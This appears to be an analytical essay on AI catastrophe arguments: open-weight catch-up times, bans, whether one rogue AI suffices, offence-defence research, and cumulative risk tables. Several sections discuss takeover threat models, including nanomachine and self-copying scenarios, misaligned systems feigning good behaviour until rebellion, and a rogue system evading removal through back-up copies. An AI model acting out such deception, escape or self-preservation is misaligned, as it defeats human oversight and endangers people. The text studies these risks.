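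Developers of open-weight models are the followers that matter most, because they publish the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anybody with suitable hardware can then run the model, train it further, and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. So the time it takes the best open-weight models to catch up with the best closed ones sets an upper limit on how long a careful company can keep a given capability from careless people. That time may be shorter if another company with a closed model is close behind and careless, or if somebody steals the leader's model.

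How much a delay helps depends on what people do with it. McAleese guessed in 2022 that each extra year of alignment research lowers the existential risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point, from a starting level of 50 per cent. By that estimate, a leading developer that spent all of a six-month lead on alignment research would lower the risk by about half a point.

He called his estimate very uncertain, and it may be too low for a pause shortly before superintelligence, because he also expects alignment research to become more useful as researchers work on systems more like the superintelligent ones. But delay also leaves humanity exposed for longer to other dangers that an aligned superintelligence might prevent. He puts the risk from natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at only about one in a million per year. The risk from engineered diseases and other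 new technologies could be higher.

### Whether a ban can work if somebody is sure to build it

In 2021 Soares wrote that gaining much more time to solve alignment would take coordination that civilisation seemed "categorically incapable" of organising. Four years later, he and Yudkowsky called for a worldwide treaty in a book. Harms says MIRI's greatest current hope is that a global ban will slow AI down long enough for alignment research to catch up. He also says that people still control their world, and that it would be madness to pretend otherwise.

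The careless-builder premise is consistent with campaigning for a ban if it means that somebody will go ahead *unless governments prevent it*. Someone who thinks a ban is unlikely to succeed can also be right to campaign for one, if every alternative is less likely to succeed. But they can't use near-certainty about a careless builder to raise their estimate of the overall risk, then ignore that near-certainty when arguing for the ban.

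Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a ban, and the chance that at least one developer goes ahead is 97 per cent without a ban and 20 per cent despite one. The overall chance is then 70% × 97% + 30% × 20%, or about 74 per cent. It would be lower if a ban were more likely or more effective. Anyone who insists on an overall chance of 97 per cent has to think that a ban will almost never happen or almost never work.

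The curse also applies to the ban itself. Bostrom and colleagues point out that it arises whenever any one member of a group can spoil something that needs everybody, such as a treaty that every signatory must ratify. Suppose a ban is a good idea, its benefit is as large as a typical error in judging it, and five governments must all agree to it. If each decides independently, the chance that at least one wrongly refuses is 58 per cent, the same as the chance that at least one of five people wrongly takes a harmful step.

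But governments don't have to decide independently. They can share evidence, bargain, and threaten or pay a government that refuses. A developer who builds in secret gives the others no chance to do this. Armstrong and colleagues recommend similar measures for races, including merging teams, building trust between countries, and agreeing to take more care than any team would choose alone. In their simplest case, with µ at 1, merging five developers into two and reducing the enmity between them from 1 to 0.5 would cut the chance of disaster from 80 per cent to zero.

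## Whether one misaligned system is enough

A careless developer causes a catastrophe only if everyone else fails to stop its system. If other people and the AI systems working for them can contain a failure, an additional developer may add defense as well as risk. The "One is enough" premise is that they can't contain it, but "enough" can mean several things.

| Meaning | What happens | What would prevent it |
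|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | One system defeats everybody soon after people lose control of it | Defenders of similar strength |
| Eventual breakthrough | People contain failures for years, until one gets through | Defences that improve faster than the danger grows |
| Build-up | No single failure is decisive, but the losses add up | Recovering what was lost after each failure |

The premise that one failure causes the catastrophe whatever other developers do is true only of a sudden takeover. An eventual breakthrough also comes from one failure, but most failures before it do limited harm. A catastrophe that builds up gradually can happen even if the premise is false.

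### The case for a sudden takeover

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares says the important question is whether a system has a "decisive strategic advantage", such as the ability to wipe out humanity in an afternoon, rather than just the ability to make a lot of money on the stock market. In his example, an AI designs nanomachines that spread silently until they are in everyone's blood, then kill everyone at once.

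He thinks the main obstacle to such a plan is the quality of thinking it requires. With an internet connection, a system could get money anonymously and hire people to do physical work, such as making RNA, without meeting them. He expects systems to gain the ability abruptly, because a small improvement in the quality of thinking can matter more than a large increase in its quantity. For example, he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours by six-year-olds.

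Carlsmith found that comparison convincing, but he wasn't sure that technologies such as nanomachines would be useless until they were complete. The first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet and improved from there. He also found takeover stories harder to tell without nanotechnology, biotechnology and almost unlimited hacking, although he thought the largest danger might come from methods nobody can think of yet. Soares answered, in Bensinger's summary, that those tools, along with direct manipulation of human minds and unknown exploits in physics, are easily sufficient. They might be, but in that answer he didn't say what tools the defenders would have by then.

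Like Yudkowsky, Soares holds that safety requires one act that stops every later dangerous system. That requirement assumes that one misaligned system is enough to destroy humanity, so it can't support that premise. If people could contain each rogue system as it appeared, they would not have to stop all of them in advance. Soares supports the premise better when he argues that destroying humanity takes a much less delicate act than protecting it.

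### What an AI would have to defeat

The commenter titotal noticed that Soares, writing as So8res in 2022, had not stated as a premise that an early rogue AI would win. Titotal also wrote that the alignment problem could be real without being an existential risk, since an AI might do things people don't want without causing their extinction.

Bensinger defended the missing premise by arguing that human intelligence is a low standard to beat. Evolution never selected people for their ability to do science or engineering, and the average person can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in under a second. A mind that could hold a hundred complex mathematical structures in view at once might find whole fields of science that people have missed. He also pointed to the board game Go, where professionals last beat a leading program about a year after a program first beat a professional. In 2017, AlphaGo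 Zero surpassed 2,500 years of human thinking about the game after about 72 hours of playing against itself. He guessed that existing computers were more than powerful enough to run AGI.

He thought these points were enough to predict that, if people don't solve alignment, at least one early AGI system would be able to defeat humanity. By "early" he usually meant within five years of when people first start building a system that could do all the work of human engineers in at least one hard science.

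Go is weak evidence about science, as Bensinger partly conceded. A program can learn Go without interacting with the physical world, while new technology, as Carlsmith points out, can require laboratories, workers and experiments. The reply's larger gap is that it compares AI with unaided people. No professional can beat the best Go programs, but another strong program can. Five years is also long enough for several developers to have powerful AI systems, so a rogue system might face other AIs as well as people.

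Bensinger can answer this, because his prediction is about a world that hasn't solved alignment. The other developers' systems may be misaligned there too, so nobody could rely on them for defence. The premise that one misaligned system is enough is therefore most plausible when alignment is hard for everyone, but that is also when the number of developers adds least to the risk.

### The 20 per cent chance that a superintelligence could not win

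Bentham's Bulldog gives a 20 per cent chance that a superintelligence could not kill or disempower everyone, even if nobody had aligned it or shut it down. Besides his doubts about secret experiments and cheap weapons, he argues that the mathematician John von Neumann, perhaps the smartest person ever, could not have taken over the world, especially without a body and connected only to a computer.

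Harms replies that software has advantages von Neumann lacked. It can copy itself almost instantly, move around the world and operate any machine. It may also have money, allies and access to laboratories, since by this stage people have failed to catch it or ban it. It does not need an exotic weapon. It could use robots with guns, or offer people pastimes more fun than sex and wait for them to die out. It would only have to beat humanity in one area, whether war, economic competition or persuasion.

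Von Neumann also lived among billions of other people, some of them nearly as clever. The relevance of his case to AI depends on whether a superintelligence would live among systems of similar ability. Harms writes mostly about what one AI could do to humanity, and less about what other AIs could do to that AI.

The 20 per cent hardly affects the blogger's total, which would rise only from 2.6 to 3.2 per cent if he became certain that a superintelligence would win. The premise matters much more to his second stage, where he gives a 70 per cent chance that present methods leave the large majority of powerful AIs aligned. If one of the exceptions defeated the aligned majority in a tenth of those worlds, and he hadn't allowed for this, his total would rise by 90% × 70% × 10%, or 6.3 points, to 8.9 per cent.

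Harms has this case in mind when he says the blogger should think more about whether attack beats defence. His examples of weapons a single rogue might use are mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in existing life) and self-replicating machines whose waste heat cooks the Earth.

### Other developers as defenders

In his report, Carlsmith argues that a system's hacking skill matters only relative to the defences of its time, because the rest of the world would also be building up its own AI and defending itself. A system that outperforms the best individual workers may still lose to the best organisations, equipped with the best technology and aligned AI. He also warns against equating "better than human" with "arbitrarily capable".

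A simple model shows how much the number of defenders could matter. Suppose each developer independently has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a dangerous system. Each developer that keeps control then has some chance of stopping each rogue system, independently of the others. Any rogue system that nobody stops causes a catastrophe.

| Number of developers | Nobody can stop a rogue | Each defender has a 2% chance | Each defender has a 30% chance |
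|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 19% | 14% |
| 5 | 41% | 38% | 13% |
| 10 | 65% | 58% | 6% |
| 20 | 88% | 76% | 0.5% |

The first column shows the many-actors argument with its premise assumed. In the last column, a second developer increases the risk, but the world is safer with ten developers than with one. If each defender has only a 2 per cent chance, it would take more than 300 developers to bring the risk back down to 10 per cent.

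The figures in the last column depend heavily on the assumption that defenders succeed or fail independently. If they all rely on the same method of defence, and it has a 30 per cent chance of working, the risk with ten developers is about 46 per cent instead of 6. Shared causes of failure therefore raise the chance that a rogue system gets past the defenders, although among developers they lower the chance that at least one fails.

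Carlsmith gives another reason, besides the extra cost of safe systems, why outnumbering a misaligned system may not be enough. Some systems that seem well behaved may be misaligned and waiting for a chance to rebel. If one rogue system disrupts society enough to make open rebellion worth the risk, others may join in. A failure that people could have contained on its own might then start a catastrophe.

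### Attack and defence in recent research

Researchers call the relative advantage of attackers and defenders the offence-defence balance. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organisations with outdated cyber defences, defines it by how much each side has to invest to win. Most of the evidence about AI's effect on this balance comes from computer security, where researchers can test both attack and defence.

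The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that an attack usually takes several steps, and defenders may detect any of them. This weakens the usual argument that attackers have the advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to find and repair them all. If an attack has six steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of going unnoticed, the whole attack has a 26 per cent chance of succeeding. An attacker that can try ten times without penalty still has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Detection therefore helps defenders much more if they can also shut down an attacker they catch.

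The update also describes a contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, in which AI found 77 per cent of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61 per cent. An attacker with the same tool would find the 16 per cent that the defenders had found but not patched. In a program with ten flaws, there would be an 83 per cent chance that at least one had been found but left unpatched. A better tool could also exploit some of the flaws the defenders had missed. The update concludes that it is unclear how the balance between attackers and defenders will change as AI improves.

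*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports live contests in which AI agents tried to break into each other's computers while protecting their own. When defenders also had to keep their services running, the difference between the rates of successful defence and successful break-in was not statistically significant. The paper calls this near-parity, but a test with too few contests can miss a real difference. The result is good evidence against the claim that attackers always have a large advantage, at least in contests where both sides have similar agents.

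Outside a contest, defenders may not have similar agents. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that many organisations struggle with basic security and that AI can carry out attacks in minutes that used to take weeks, so effective defences may not be in place in time. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, the researcher Andrew Lohn expects AI to speed up the discovery of flaws and to create more complicated products that need defending, but perhaps also to help people design products with fewer flaws.

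The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that research meant for defence can help attackers, since a tool that finds flaws is useful to both. It also cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. This matters for the premise because a rogue system could choose where to attack. Even if defence matched attack in computer security, that would be little protection against an engineered disease.

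This research measures break-ins or considers people who use AI to do harm, and none of it is about an AI trying to take power from humanity. The contests used systems from 2025, which are much weaker than the best systems now. Still, the research is a reason not to assume that either attack or defence always wins.

### Whether people could learn from smaller failures

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that many systems will fall between harmless and unstoppable. The three co-founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the question. They give the example of Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which couldn't easily take over the world either. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range, where people can see failures and correct them, as they did with cars and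 planes.

Barnett and his co-authors are answering a version of Yudkowsky's claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when engineers can test their ideas on an AI too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when those ideas have to work. They respond to the objection that capabilities may grow slowly by comparing AIs to captive dragons, which will roast their owners once grown, no matter how long that takes. Barnett and his co-authors reply that dragons don't exist, whereas language models have become much more controllable from one version to the next.

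The middle range probably exists, and the incidents that led OpenAI to pause training in 2026 are examples of failures within it. But it could be less useful than expected for two reasons. First, Carlsmith suggests that a system clever enough to see the benefits of power may also see the danger of getting caught, so the period in which misaligned systems misbehave openly could be short or might never happen. Second, the lessons from these failures have to reach the developers who are least interested in them.

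Microsoft can't take over the world, partly because other companies and governments have comparable power. A slow increase in capabilities is therefore reassuring only if no developer, and no AI, gets far ahead of the rest.

### Failures over many years

Even if defenders usually win, they have to keep winning. The chance of at least one decisive failure over several years follows the same rule as the leaking windows, with years in place of windows. Suppose the chance of a decisive failure in the first year is 2 per cent.

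| Years | Risk stays at 2% a year | Defences cut it by a tenth each year | It grows by a twentieth each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 12% | 22% |
| 30 | 45% | 18% | 74% |
| 50 | 64% | 18% | 99% |

In the middle column, the total risk never goes much above 18 per cent, however long the danger lasts. Most of the risk comes in the first decade, so defences that arrive in year twenty do little good. In the last column, the yearly risk grows slowly, but catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain.

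The number of developers affects which column is closest to the truth. The yearly risk is roughly the number of serious failures multiplied by the chance that each one gets past defences. If additional developers increase failures by 10 per cent a year, defenders have to lower that chance by about 9 per cent a year to keep the risk constant.

If systems had done a trillion dollars of damage by 2040, Carlsmith's 40 per cent for Disempowerment would be equivalent to a constant risk of about 1.7 per cent a year until 2070. People who think that defenders would almost always prevail in a given year may therefore agree with him without realising it.

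These totals treat each year's risk as independent, which exaggerates the total if the same unknown fact sets the risk in every year. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 4 per cent or zero, depending on whether attack beats defence. The average is still 2 per cent, but the total over 30 years is 35 per cent instead of 45. The total also stops growing if somebody ends the danger, for example through a lasting ban or the kind of decisive act Soares wants.

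### Losses that add up

Carlsmith's fifth stage, Disempowerment, covers all three meanings because it counts the power-seeking of all systems together. It already includes the case where one rogue system is enough, so pointing out that possibility isn't enough to justify raising his 40 per cent estimate. Showing that no single system could defeat everyone wouldn't reduce the estimate to zero either.

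He says the main danger is broader than one dominant AI. No single human or institution rules the world, but chimpanzees have lost control of their future to humans. In the same way, many misaligned systems could compete and bargain with one another while people had no say. He thinks humanity's position would be tenuous if nearly all the most capable systems were seeking power in misaligned ways and driving most scientific and economic growth.

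Whether small losses add up to a catastrophe depends on whether people can reverse them. Suppose that each year rogue systems take 2 per cent of the money, computers and infrastructure that people still control, and people recover none of it. After 35 years, people would control about half of what they started with, though no single year would have looked like a catastrophe. If they recovered each year's losses before the next, they would still control nearly everything.

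Recovery could require drastic measures. Carlsmith imagines a system with so many back-up copies that people could remove them all only by shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. People might decide to share power with it instead. He doubts that this arrangement would be stable, because a system with long-term goals that had already taken power would have reason to take more.
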